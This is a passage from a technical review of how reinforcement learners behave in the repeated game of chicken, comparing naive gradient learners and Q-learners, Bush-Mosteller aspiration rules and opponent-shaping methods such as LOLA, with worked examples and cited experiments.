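A Q-learner estimates the reward from each action rather than following a slope. It moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It is still naive if it treats its opponent as part of a fixed environment. Once one Q-learner goes straight most of the time, the other usually gets S for swerving and P for going straight, so it learns to swerve. The first then keeps getting T, which confirms its estimate that going straight is better.

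Q-learners also need to explore by trying actions that currently look worse. In Boltzmann exploration, the choice between two actions becomes more random as their estimated values get closer together or as a parameter called temperature rises. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) found that when exploration is low, learning in a coordination game has three resting points, one near each of the two pure equilibria and one near the mixed equilibrium. Only the first two are stable. Swapping the labels of one player's actions turns chicken into a coordination game, so the same result holds, and Q-learners that explore little should end up in a one-sided outcome.

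Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor-critic learners, which estimate the value of their actions and use those estimates to adjust a separate policy. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable only if all nearby policies converge to it. They proved that without exploration, no equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability can be asymptotically stable. With enough exploration, such a point can become stable. They didn't test chicken, and their two examples are a version of matching pennies, in which the players' interests are directly opposed, and a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions change the environment.

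Their equation for how policies change is easy to apply to it, however. If z is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and η is the strength of exploration, then in Hutter's game z changes at the rate

30 − 40q − ηz.

The last term pulls the policy back towards 50–50. A small gap between the two players' policies grows if η is less than 40p(1 − p) and shrinks if η is greater. The threshold is about η = 9.3, where both players swerve 63% of the time, and above it neither player can dominate.

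At the dividing line, the players crash in 14% of rounds and average 17 each, compared with the 20 they would average if one dominated the other. More exploration makes them crash even more often. Exploration can make chicken fairer by preventing either player from committing to an action, but this lack of commitment also causes crashes.

In Geng and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a moderate amount of exploration removed the defecting outcome and left cooperation as the only attractor. Cooperation in their game preserves a prosperous environment, which benefits players who care enough about the future. Ordinary chicken has no such environment, so this result gives little reason to expect exploration to lead to mutual swerving. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes how two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma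 can end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or none, depending on their learning rate and discount factor.

### Learners that remember earlier rounds

An agent that remembers past rounds could learn to retaliate or take turns, but one round of memory wasn't enough for Garcia Segura and colleagues' agents to do so.

An experiment by Hutter on the prisoner's dilemma suggests why naive learners stop retaliating. He started two of them close to a policy of cooperating with a predicted cooperator and defecting against a predicted defector. They cooperated well at first, but began to cooperate less after a few hundred updates. Unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher against a near-perfect reciprocator, so each agent drifted toward it, which gave its opponent less and less reason to cooperate. Retaliation would presumably be at least as hard to sustain in chicken, where it means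 a crash.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) provides the main evidence on longer memory. It simulates both the AI agents and the people they play against. The AI agent is a Q-learner that maximises its average payoff. The "learning human" is a Q-learner that chooses according to prospect theory, a model of human decisions developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. This learner judges each outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, gives losses 2.25 times the weight of equal gains, and exaggerates small probabilities. The reference point is based on the learner's own past payoffs, its opponent's past payoffs, or the values it has learned to expect.

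The third type, the "aware human", knows the payoffs and doesn't learn. It works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then chooses the action that yields more against that reply. Waldner and colleagues use payoffs of T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10 in chicken, so the aware human expects 1 from going straight and −1 from swerving, and always goes straight. Learners swerve when they play against it, but two aware humans crash in every round.

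Each experiment ran for 50,000 steps, and the learners remembered either nothing or the last two rounds. Without memory, most pairs reached one-sided outcomes, although in a few unstable pairs one agent swerved about 95% of the time and the other about 50%. With memory, the policies fell into three groups. In one group they were pure, as before, in another both players swerved about 80% of the time, and in the third both swerved about 60% of the time. In this game's mixed equilibrium, both players swerve 90% of the time, more often than in either of the last two groups.

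Waldner and colleagues call the last two groups mixed strategies, but the payoffs suggest that the players coordinated. If two players each swerved 80% of the time independently, they would crash in 4% of rounds and average −0.4. At 60%, they would crash in 16% and average −1.6. Yet for two of the three kinds of reference point, the learners' payoffs converged to about 0, which is what they would get if they used their memory to avoid crashing. A pair at 80% could, for instance, both swerve in 60% of rounds and each swerve alone in 20%.

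This may be the best sign so far that naive learners can take turns swerving in chicken, but it is indirect because the study reports how often each agent swerved, not how often each of the four outcomes occurred or in what order.

Memory seems to explain the new groups better than prospect theory does. The prospect-theory calculation changed the learning human's choice in more than 7% of cases in some match-ups, but Waldner and colleagues found no correlation between high rates of such changes and unexpected mixing. Loss aversion also did not consistently put the learning human at a disadvantage against the AI agent with memory, though it might be expected to make the human give way to avoid the −10 crash. Without memory, the learning human did better than the AI agent under two of the three reference points.

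### Why greed leads to domination instead of mutual defection

In terms of greed and fear, the slope that a naive learner follows is

−(q × greed + (1 − q) × fear).

In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are both 10, so the slope is −10 whatever the opponent does. For the two players who started at 0.51 and 0.49, the probability of cooperating would fall by 0.05 with each update and reach zero within 11 updates, so their initial difference would have no lasting effect. Hutter's naive learners did end in mutual defection, as did those of Garcia Segura and colleagues, which averaged 1.00 each with no measurable variation between seeds.

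In chicken, greed draws a player towards going straight only while its opponent swerves often enough. As one player goes straight more often, the other has less reason to do the same, and fear, which is negative here, pushes it back towards swerving. Both players have the same incentive to exploit a swerver, but only one can end up doing so.

This outcome still requires greed. If T is below R, the slope is positive for every q, and both naive learners end up always swerving. But greed doesn't determine who dominates, since both players have the same amount of it. It also contributes only 10 of the 40 in the rate at which they separate, while the other 30 comes from the penalty for crashing.

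Learning follows a third pattern in the stag hunt, where only fear favours defection. With the payoffs of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the slope is 2q − 1, so each player's incentive to cooperate grows as the other cooperates more. Differences between the players shrink while any shared leaning towards cooperation or defection grows, so they end up choosing the same action. In 90% of runs with two naive learners, both settled on defection, the safe but less rewarding option.

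The players in Hutter's chicken game average 20, twice what the same learners get from mutual defection in his prisoner's dilemma, even though mutual defection is much worse in chicken. Only one player benefits, because the one that yields gets 0, less than the 10 it would have received in the prisoner's dilemma.

The largest recent study of naive gradient learners, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), also uses the prisoner's dilemma. It simulated 2,500 agents that each learned from games against the whole population. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its opponent cooperated and another after its opponent defected. When all the agents learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied, they converged on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow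 learners stayed likely to return cooperation long enough for the others to learn that cooperating earned them higher payoffs.

That mechanism may not apply to chicken. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever its opponent does, so greed and fear are equal, whereas in chicken they have opposite signs.

In a large population, if each agent had a single swerving probability and learned from its average payoff against everyone, all agents would face the same slope, 30 minus 40 times the population's average swerving probability. Their swerving probabilities would rise or fall together until the average reached 0.75, and then stop changing. A naive learner can force a particular opponent to yield only if that opponent's payoff depends heavily on the learner's actions, as it does when the same two agents keep meeting.

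## Can learners that judge only whether a payoff satisfied them reach mutual swerving?

Two learners can reach mutual swerving without knowing the payoffs or observing each other, as long as each treats yielding (swerving while the other goes straight) as a failure and mutual swerving as a success. Naive gradient learners end in domination because the player who yields can't do better by changing only its own action. A learner that compares each payoff with a fixed standard moves away from yielding anyway, because the payoff falls short of that standard, even if this leads to a crash. The figures below for chicken are calculated from the update rule unless a source is named.

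### The Bush-Mosteller rule

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published the rule in 1955 as a model of learning in psychology. Each player has an aspiration level, A, and a payoff satisfies the player if it is higher than A. "Satisfies" refers only to this comparison. Macy and Flache used a version of the rule in their 2002 study of the three social dilemmas, and Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated it. The player first turns its payoff π into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

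s = (π − A) / (the largest distance between A and any of the four payoffs).

If the player had chosen its action with probability p, the new probability of that action is

- p + (1 − p) · l · s if s is positive;
- p + p · l · s if s is negative,

where l is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Take Hutter's payoffs of 40, 30, 0 and −30, with an aspiration of 15 and a learning rate of 0.5. The crash payoff is farthest from the aspiration, at a distance of 45, so the stimuli for T, R, S and P are 5/9, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. The updates are then simple:

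- After mutual swerving, each player's probability of going straight falls by a sixth.
- After a one-sided outcome, the swerver's probability of swerving falls by a sixth and the other player's falls by 28%.
- After a crash, each player's probability of going straight halves.

Here is one possible sequence of rounds between players A and B:

| Round | Outcome | A's swerving probability afterwards | B's swerving probability afterwards |
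|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A swerves, B goes straight | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Crash | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Both swerve | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Both swerve | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 5 | Both swerve | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 6 | A goes straight, B swerves | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In the first round, A swerves and B goes straight. Both then become more likely to go straight, because A's payoff was below its aspiration and B's was above. This makes a crash more likely, but a crash makes both players more likely to swerve. Mutual swerving is the only outcome that gives both players more than their aspiration of 15, so it is the only one that both become more likely to repeat.

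### How chance leads to lasting cooperation

Macy and Flache described two kinds of attractor. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, both players repeat an outcome that satisfies them both, so neither has reason to change. In a self-correcting equilibrium, satisfying and unsatisfying payoffs balance, so the expected change in each player's choice probabilities is zero. Izquierdo and colleagues tightened the second definition by requiring that play return to that point after a small disturbance.

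With Hutter's payoffs and an aspiration of 15, each player swerves 57% of the time at the self-correcting equilibrium. Differences between the players shrink near this equilibrium, unlike near the mixed equilibrium for naive gradient learners. But the players do badly there, crashing in 18% of rounds and averaging about 14 each, compared with an average of 20 if one dominated the other.

These learners can reach mutual swerving by luck. If both happen to swerve several times in a row, each satisfying payoff makes them more likely to swerve again, and the run may never end. Macy and Flache called this stochastic collusion. In *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, Flache and Macy (2002) found that the Roth-Erev model, another model of reinforcement learning, predicts it too.

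If two players each swerve with probability 0.95, there is a 90% chance that both will swerve next and become slightly more likely to do so again. But the expected change in their probability of swerving is negative, because a rare defection undoes many small gains. An average over many runs can therefore hide that individual runs are settling into cooperation.

Izquierdo and colleagues report a proof from 2007 that covers every two-player, two-action game. If both players' aspirations are above the payoff a player can guarantee itself, and mutual cooperation satisfies both players, play converges to mutual cooperation with probability 1. In chicken the guaranteed payoff is S, which is 0 in Hutter's game, so aspirations between 0 and 30 meet these conditions. In his prisoner's dilemma the guaranteed payoff is P, which is 10, so the range is only 10 to 30.

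The proof concerns the very long run, and the three dilemmas differ in how easily players reach lasting cooperation by chance. Macy and Flache studied a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. Swapping P and S makes it chicken, and swapping T and R instead makes it a stag hunt. The table's last column gives the chance that two players at the self-correcting equilibrium start an unbroken run of cooperation in the next round.

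| Game | Probability of cooperating at the self-correcting equilibrium | Chance of starting an unbroken run |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.37 | 0.15% |
| Chicken | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.50 | 8% |

Learners reach mutual cooperation more readily in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma because its worst payoff comes from mutual defection, which pushes both players harder towards cooperating. They reach it even more readily in the stag hunt because mutual cooperation gives the best payoff and therefore the strongest reinforcement.

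In some of Macy and Flache's experiments, every run locked into mutual cooperation. This puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues, because under the learning rule a probability can approach 1 but never reach it. They suggest that the computer's rounding may explain any run in which a probability reached exactly 1.

### When the aspiration is too low or too high

If both players have an aspiration of −10 in Hutter's game, a player is satisfied even when it swerves and the other goes straight. Either one-sided outcome can then lock in, and so can mutual swerving. If both players are almost certain to swerve but one goes straight, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers that player's probability of swerving to about a half, while the other player, which got 0, becomes even more likely to swerve. Slow learners with this aspiration tend to end in a one-sided outcome, because the expected changes in their probabilities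 of swerving widen any gap between them.

If the threshold for satisfaction is below −30, every payoff is satisfying, and players can even learn to keep crashing. Izquierdo and colleagues note that this case of the rule is related to the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which an action spreads if its payoff is above average. In chicken, two players following those dynamics separate into a dominator and a swerver, much as naive gradient learners do. The 2016 study *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* examined learners that favour whichever action has had the higher average payoff. In games where neither action is always better, these learners settled on a pure Nash equilibrium, which in chicken means that one player swerves and the other drives straight.

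An aspiration above R causes the opposite problem. With an aspiration of 35, no outcome satisfies both players, so they never settle. If they learn in small steps, their probability of swerving hovers around 0.54, they crash in about a fifth of rounds, and they average a payoff of about 12.5 each per round.

Unequal aspirations can decide which player dominates. If one player's aspiration is −10 and the other's is 35, both are satisfied only when the first yields to the second. A player with a low aspiration could therefore gain from a higher one, as long as its opponent isn't equally demanding.

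Even within the range where mutual swerving is the only stable outcome, the exact aspiration matters a great deal. At a learning rate of 0.5, the chance of starting an unbroken run of mutual swerving from the self-correcting equilibrium is 7.7% with an aspiration of 5, 0.28% with 15, and about 2 in 10 billion with 25. The chance falls because mutual swerving reinforces itself less as the aspiration gets closer to R.

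A severe crash penalty has a similar effect, because the rule divides each payoff's distance from the aspiration by the largest such distance. In the game of Lu and colleagues, with an aspiration of −0.5, mutual swerving produces a stimulus of only 0.005, while a crash produces −1. Slow learners would stay near a swerving probability of 0.89 and average about −1.2, less than they would get by always swerving. *Dynamic Simulation of the Game of Chicken* also found, with a different learning model, that changing the temptation or the loss from a crash could drastically alter the chance of locking into cooperation.

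A standard can also be an ideal level that agents want their payoffs to be close to, rather than a minimum they want to exceed. In the 2013 study *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, agents with a moderate ideal came to treat swerving as the better action whatever their opponent did, and all the simulated pairs approached mutual swerving. Agents with a high ideal, which the study calls power-motivated, produced an exploiter. But the moderate agents prefer R to T, so they have no greed to overcome.

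### Learning speed and mistakes

Cooperation by luck requires fast learning. Izquierdo and colleagues ran Macy and Flache's prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times at each of two learning rates. At a rate of 0.5, nearly all players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At 1/16, they were still clustered around the self-correcting equilibrium after more than two million rounds. Slower learning also makes cooperation less likely in chicken. With Hutter's payoffs and an aspiration of 15, reducing the learning rate from 0.5 to 1/16 lowers the chance of starting an unbroken run from 0.28% to less than one in 100 billion billion. The proof of convergence still holds, but it is no longer useful for predicting the outcome of an experiment of realistic length.

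Slow learning can help some kinds of learners. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulated a repeated stag hunt between two agents that didn't know the payoffs. The agents reached the best outcome when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes.

Mistakes damage cooperation under the Bush-Mosteller rule. When Izquierdo and colleagues made players take the wrong action once in 1,000 rounds, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma kept breaking down and re-forming. Cooperation took much longer to recover at lower learning rates.

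Cooperation should recover from a defection somewhat more easily in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the chicken version of Macy and Flache's game, two players who were almost certain to swerve have a 3% chance of starting an unbroken run of mutual swerving immediately after one of them defects. The equivalent chance in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.8%. The exploited player's payoff falls less far short of its aspiration in chicken, so that player stays more willing to cooperate.

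Small random variations in payoffs are less of a threat. With an aspiration of 15 in Hutter's game, the nearest payoffs are 0 and 30, so noise of less than 15 changes the size of an update but never its direction. Larger noise can make mutual swerving look like a failure. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes a study of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma in which noise with occasional extreme values increased cooperation, while bell-curve noise didn't. Those agents had no aspiration level, so the finding may not apply to learners that have one.

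### Win-stay, lose-shift

The Bush-Mosteller rule becomes win-stay, lose-shift if the aspiration lies between S and R and the latest payoff completely determines the next move. Under this strategy, a defection leads to one crash and then a return to swerving. Two players using it reach mutual swerving within two rounds from any start.

Win-stay, lose-shift players therefore handle mistakes much better than tit-for-tat players. If each player takes the wrong action in 1% of rounds, a win-stay, lose-shift pair averages about 28.6 in Hutter's game, while a tit-for-tat pair averages 10. But each mistake usually leads to a crash for the win-stay, lose-shift pair. In the game of Lu and colleagues, the same error rate lowers their average to about −2, which is worse than always yielding.

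Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, simulated agents that learned which strategy to use for a whole repeated game instead of which move to make next. In chicken, the most common strategies were win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects permanently. Across their four games, pairs that converged quickly ended up cooperating, while very slow pairs didn't. The agents needed these strategies from the start, so the result doesn't show that a learner would discover them.

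### Aspirations that adapt

So far the aspiration has been fixed, and someone must have chosen a suitable one. A player might instead learn what to expect. In the version described in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), the new aspiration is a weighted average of the old one and the latest payoff:

new A = (1 − h) · A + h · π,

where h is the speed of adjustment. This process, called habituation, undermines both parts of the explanation above.

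Mutual swerving becomes less rewarding as the aspiration rises towards 30. Suppose two players start with swerving probabilities of 0.5 and aspirations of 15, and the divisor in the stimulus stays at 45. If h is 0.1, each player's probability of going straight never falls below about 9%, however long they both keep swerving, so the run of mutual swerving must eventually end. If h is 0.01, that probability can fall to about one in 70 million.

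Yielding, however, becomes easier to accept. With a habituation rate h of 0.1, four consecutive crashes lower an aspiration of 15 to just below 0, so the payoff of 0 for yielding then counts as a success. Macy and Flache concluded that habituation destabilises cooperation and stabilises defection. In chicken, habituation can also stabilise domination, where one player keeps yielding to the other.

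Later work was more favourable to slow adaptation. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) cites several studies in which reinforcement learners generally failed to cooperate in social dilemmas, including a 1999 study of adapting aspirations by Posch, Pichler and Sigmund. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) modifies the models from 1999 and 2002 and reports that players established mutual cooperation within 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but only if they responded strongly to the difference between payoff and aspiration and their aspirations adjusted slowly.

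Players could also judge their payoffs against those of other pairs. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many two-firm markets in which firms must eventually aspire to at least the average profit across the economy. Nearly all starting points led to the outcome with the highest joint profit. In Hutter's game that outcome would be mutual swerving, and a player who always yielded couldn't come to be satisfied with a payoff of 0 while other pairs averaged more. In the other two experimental versions of chicken, domination gives the same joint payoff as mutual swerving, so the argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

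### Opponents that learn differently

All these routes to cooperation rely on both players responding to failure in the same way. Suppose a Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration of 15 meets an opponent that always goes straight. Neither action satisfies the learner, so it keeps switching between them. If it learns in small steps, it swerves in about 63% of rounds and crashes in the rest. This makes aggression much less profitable for the opponent, which averages only about 14, but the learner itself averages −11, whereas a naive gradient learner would learn to yield and get 0.

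Against a naive gradient learner, the same rule tends to produce domination. The Bush-Mosteller learner's probability of swerving falls below 0.75, where swerving becomes the naive learner's better action, so the naive learner moves towards always swerving. Both actions then satisfy the Bush-Mosteller learner, but going straight is reinforced more strongly because it brings 40 instead of 30. If the Bush-Mosteller learner learns in small steps, it ends up always going straight while the naive learner always swerves.

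## What does an agent gain by anticipating how its opponent will learn?

In chicken, an agent that anticipates how its opponent will learn usually gets the better role, going straight while the opponent swerves. Unlike a naive learner, it accounts for its effect on the opponent's learning, so it will go straight even when swerving would have a higher payoff against the opponent's current policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an update rule that works this way. The worked examples below apply LOLA to the published payoffs, mostly Hutter's, and the experimental results come from the papers named.

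### Looking one step ahead

Suppose A and B each swerve half the time, so each averages 10 in Hutter's game. A considers swerving only 40% of the time. If B kept swerving half the time, A's average would fall to 9, so a naive learner would reject the change.

But B is learning too. If B is a naive learner with a learning rate of 0.005 and A swerves half the time, B's next update raises its swerving probability from 0.50 to 0.55, and A then averages 12.5. If A swerves 40% of the time, the update raises B's swerving probability to 0.57 and A then averages about 12.8, so going straight more often now looks better.

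LOLA makes this comparison with derivatives. Let p be the agent's swerving probability and q its opponent's, with U(p, q) the agent's average payoff and W(p, q) the opponent's. A naive learner follows the slope of U(p, q) with respect to p. A LOLA agent instead evaluates

U(p, q + λ · ∂W/∂q),

which is its payoff after the opponent has taken one naive learning step. Here λ is the look-ahead rate, the size of the step that the agent assumes. The agent then differentiates the whole expression with respect to p, including the p inside the opponent's step. For small λ, the result has three parts:

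- the naive gradient, ∂U/∂p;
- anticipation, λ · (∂W/∂q) · (∂²U/∂p∂q);
- shaping, λ · (∂U/∂q) · (∂²W/∂p∂q).

An agent that anticipates its opponent's learning adjusts its own policy to the one the opponent is about to adopt, treating the opponent's next learning step as fixed. In shaping, the agent accounts for its influence on that step. It multiplies how much it would gain from a change in the opponent's policy by how much it can alter the opponent's incentive to make that change.

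Versions of the rule differ in which parts they include. Zhang and Lesser studied the combination of the naive and anticipation parts in 2010. Hutter cites their proof that this combination leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if the learning rates are small enough. Foerster and colleagues used only the naive and shaping parts. Hutter's version includes all three and calculates the payoff after the opponent's step exactly instead of using the approximation for small λ.

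### Why shaping rewards commitment

With Hutter's chicken payoffs, U = −40pq + 30p + 70q − 30, and W is the same with p and q swapped. The three parts are then

- naive gradient: 30 − 40q;
- anticipation: −40λ(30 − 40p);
- shaping: −40λ(70 − 40p).

If both players swerve half the time and λ is 0.005, these three terms equal 10, −2 and −10. The first, the naive gradient, favours swerving, but the three sum to −2, so the LOLA agent goes straight more often.

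Anticipation can favour either action, depending on how often the agent itself swerves. If it swerves less than 75% of the time, it expects its opponent to swerve more, which makes going straight more attractive. Above 75%, it expects its opponent to go straight more often, which is a reason to swerve.

Shaping favours going straight whatever the two probabilities are. The 70 − 40p is the agent's gain from having an opponent that swerves instead of going straight, and it is never less than 30. The −40 is the effect of the agent's swerving on its opponent's incentive to swerve. In terms of the payoffs, the shaping part is

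−λ × (greed − fear) × [p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)].

With Hutter's payoffs, greed minus fear is 40, and 30 of that comes from the loss in a crash. A worse crash therefore gives a LOLA agent a stronger incentive to go straight, because the agent predicts that the danger will make its opponent swerve. In Lu and colleagues' game, where each player loses 100 in a crash, greed minus fear is 100, and greed accounts for only 1 of that.

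Two naive learners that started at swerving probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 ended with the first always yielding. If the first uses LOLA with all three parts, a learning rate of 0.005 and a look-ahead rate of 0.005, the roles reverse:

| Update | LOLA agent's swerving probability | Naive learner's swerving probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 0.699 |
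| 6 | 0.284 | 0.844 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

This takes nine updates, compared with 28 for the naive pair.

The outcome still depends on where the agents start. Against a naive learner that starts at 0.5, this LOLA agent ends up dominating if it starts below about 0.71, whereas a naive learner in its place would have to start below 0.5. Tripling the look-ahead rate raises the LOLA agent's limit to about 0.95. A LOLA agent that starts very accommodating against an aggressive opponent can still end up yielding.

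### Encounters with less far-sighted opponents

In the experiments of Lu and colleagues (2022), LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, which averaged −0.97. The gap between the scores means LOLA dominated at least 95% of rounds. The scores also sum to nearly zero, which implies there were almost no crashes.

Lu and colleagues observed that after a single update against most random policies, LOLA went straight with high probability. The size of their payoffs may explain why one update was enough. In the earlier example with sigmoid policies that started at 0.5, a naive learner's first update added about 12 to the sigmoid input that sets its probability of swerving. If its opponent uses LOLA with only the naive and shaping parts and a look-ahead rate of 1, the opponent's first update subtracts about 67 from its own input. The naive learner then almost always swerves, while the LOLA agent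 almost never does.

*Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) later found a weaker advantage after training 1,024 pairs of memory-one policies for 300 updates each. LOLA averaged 0.38 against a naive learner's −0.40, so the share of rounds in which it dominated was only about 39 percentage points higher than the share in which the naive learner did. Step size could be part of the reason. Cooijmans and colleagues used average payoffs per round instead of discounted sums, and with their discount factor of 0.96 this makes steps 25 times smaller at the same learning rate. But it isn't clear whether Lu and colleagues used sums for chicken, so memory or some other difference may matter more.

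The same experiment also supports the point about starting positions. M-MAML, the naive learner with a learned starting policy, averaged 0.78 against LOLA's −0.80. Cooijmans and colleagues attribute its success to an aggressive initial policy. But in the earlier experiment, LOLA beat M-MAML by 0.40 to −0.42. A naive learner can evidently beat LOLA by starting aggressively enough, but the result depends on the settings.

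Hutter (2020, revised 2021) tested whether one anticipating agent could outmanoeuvre another that assumed a smaller step. Both agents used LOLA with an actual learning rate of 1, but one had a look-ahead rate of 3 and the other 1. Over 100 runs, the agent with the higher look-ahead rate averaged 33.00 and its opponent 9.80. If every run ended in one of the four pure outcomes, these averages and their error bars fit only one combination: that agent dominated in 72 runs, its opponent dominated in 14, and both swerved in 14.

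The advantage was even clearer with stable opponent shaping (SOS), a variant that limits the shaping part. An agent with a look-ahead rate of 1 averaged exactly 0 against one with a rate of 3, the same payoff a player gets by always yielding to an opponent that always goes straight.

Hutter's agents could choose their moves by predicting each other, and the winning SOS agent learned to stop doing so. Its probability of acting on a prediction fell towards zero, as did its probability of swerving when it acted without one. Hutter compares this to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Once the agent no longer responds to its opponent's predicted move, the opponent can only choose between yielding and crashing. The commitment works because the opponent can detect it, either by predicting the agent's move or from the payoffs it receives while learning.

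A larger look-ahead rate isn't always better, because the opponent's current gradient is a poor guide to what its policy will be many steps later. An agent with a very high rate may act as if its opponent had already yielded.

### Why the same rule leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

LOLA became known for producing cooperation. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. Two naive learners averaged −1.98.

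The difference from chicken is also visible when only one of the players uses LOLA:

| Game | Experiment | LOLA against a naive learner | Naive learner against LOLA | Two naive learners, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Foerster and colleagues | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Lu and colleagues | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooijmans and colleagues | −1.36 | −1.38 | −1.99 |
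| Chicken | Lu and colleagues | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.00 |
| Chicken | Cooijmans and colleagues | 0.38 | −0.40 | −0.05 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, while in chicken it does worse. The shaping part of LOLA is meant to make the opponent cooperate in both games, but the agent must act differently in each to achieve this.

If each player has a single probability of cooperating, shaping has no effect in these versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Greed equals fear, so the opponent's incentive to defect is the same however often the agent cooperates. The agent can change that incentive only by making its own cooperation conditional.

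Suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after its opponent cooperated and with probability b after its opponent defected, while the opponent cooperates with probability q regardless of history. Over a long game with Hutter's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the slope of the opponent's average payoff with respect to q is

30(a − b) − 10.

The opponent therefore learns to cooperate only if a exceeds b by more than a third. Since the agent gains when its opponent cooperates, shaping pushes a up and b down, towards tit-for-tat. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and the look-ahead rate is 0.03, the naive gradient is −5 for both a and b, but the total gradient is 25 for a and −35 for b. The agent becomes more likely to cooperate after its opponent cooperates and less likely to do so after its opponent defects.

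The agent must then keep rewarding cooperation to maintain it. If it always defects, a and b are both 0, the opponent's slope is −10, and the opponent goes back to defecting. In this example, the shaping part keeps a at 1 even when the opponent always cooperates, as long as the look-ahead rate is above 0.025. Below that rate, the temptation to exploit a reliable cooperator outweighs the shaping part. Hutter also found that LOLA agents kept defecting in his prisoner's dilemma when the look-ahead rate was very small, while mutual cooperation was almost certain when the assumed step was about three times the actual one.

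In the same calculation for chicken, LOLA again raises a and lowers b from probabilities of 0.5, so the agent rewards swerving and retaliates against going straight. But if b falls to zero and the opponent learns to swerve more than 87.5% of the time, all three parts of the gradient push a down too. The agent then stops rewarding its opponent for swerving. The opponent keeps swerving anyway, because its slope is still 30 against an agent that always goes straight, so a shaping agent in chicken doesn't need to offer anything in return.

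### What LOLA assumes about its opponent

To calculate the opponent's next learning step, a LOLA agent needs the opponent's policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by having the agent estimate the opponent's policy from the opponent's moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters.

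Estimating gradients from sampled games also weakened the effect. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the probability of tit-for-tat fell from 81% with exact gradients to 66% with sampled ones. The shaping part needs second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples. Garcia Segura and colleagues say this need for second derivatives is one reason existing shaping methods can't be applied directly to language models.

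LOLA also anticipates only one update by its opponent. In chicken, an agent that forces its opponent to yield may benefit for the rest of the game, but LOLA's objective includes only the gain after the next update. Raising the look-ahead rate partly compensates by treating many small steps as one large step. However, that step follows the opponent's current gradient, so it misses any later change in direction.

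The effect of shaping also depends on how the agents represent their policies. *LOQA* (2024), which introduces a later shaping method, describes another variant, POLA, as an idealised LOLA that doesn't depend on this choice. With ordinary LOLA, if a sigmoid gives the opponent's swerving probability q, the small-λ formula multiplies shaping by q²(1 − q)² relative to the naive gradient. Shaping is therefore over 600 times weaker against an opponent that swerves 1% of the time than against one that swerves half the time. Because the agent's update gives so little weight to changing an opponent that almost never swerves, the agent is likely to yield.

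LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. When it played the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary LOLA agent, it averaged −1.17 and its opponent −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents, which averaged −1.04 each. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that each higher version assumes its opponent is one level below itself, so two identical agents always model each other incorrectly. In chicken, two LOLA agents may both keep going straight because each expects the other to yield.

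## Why do two anticipating agents crash, and which update rules avoid it?

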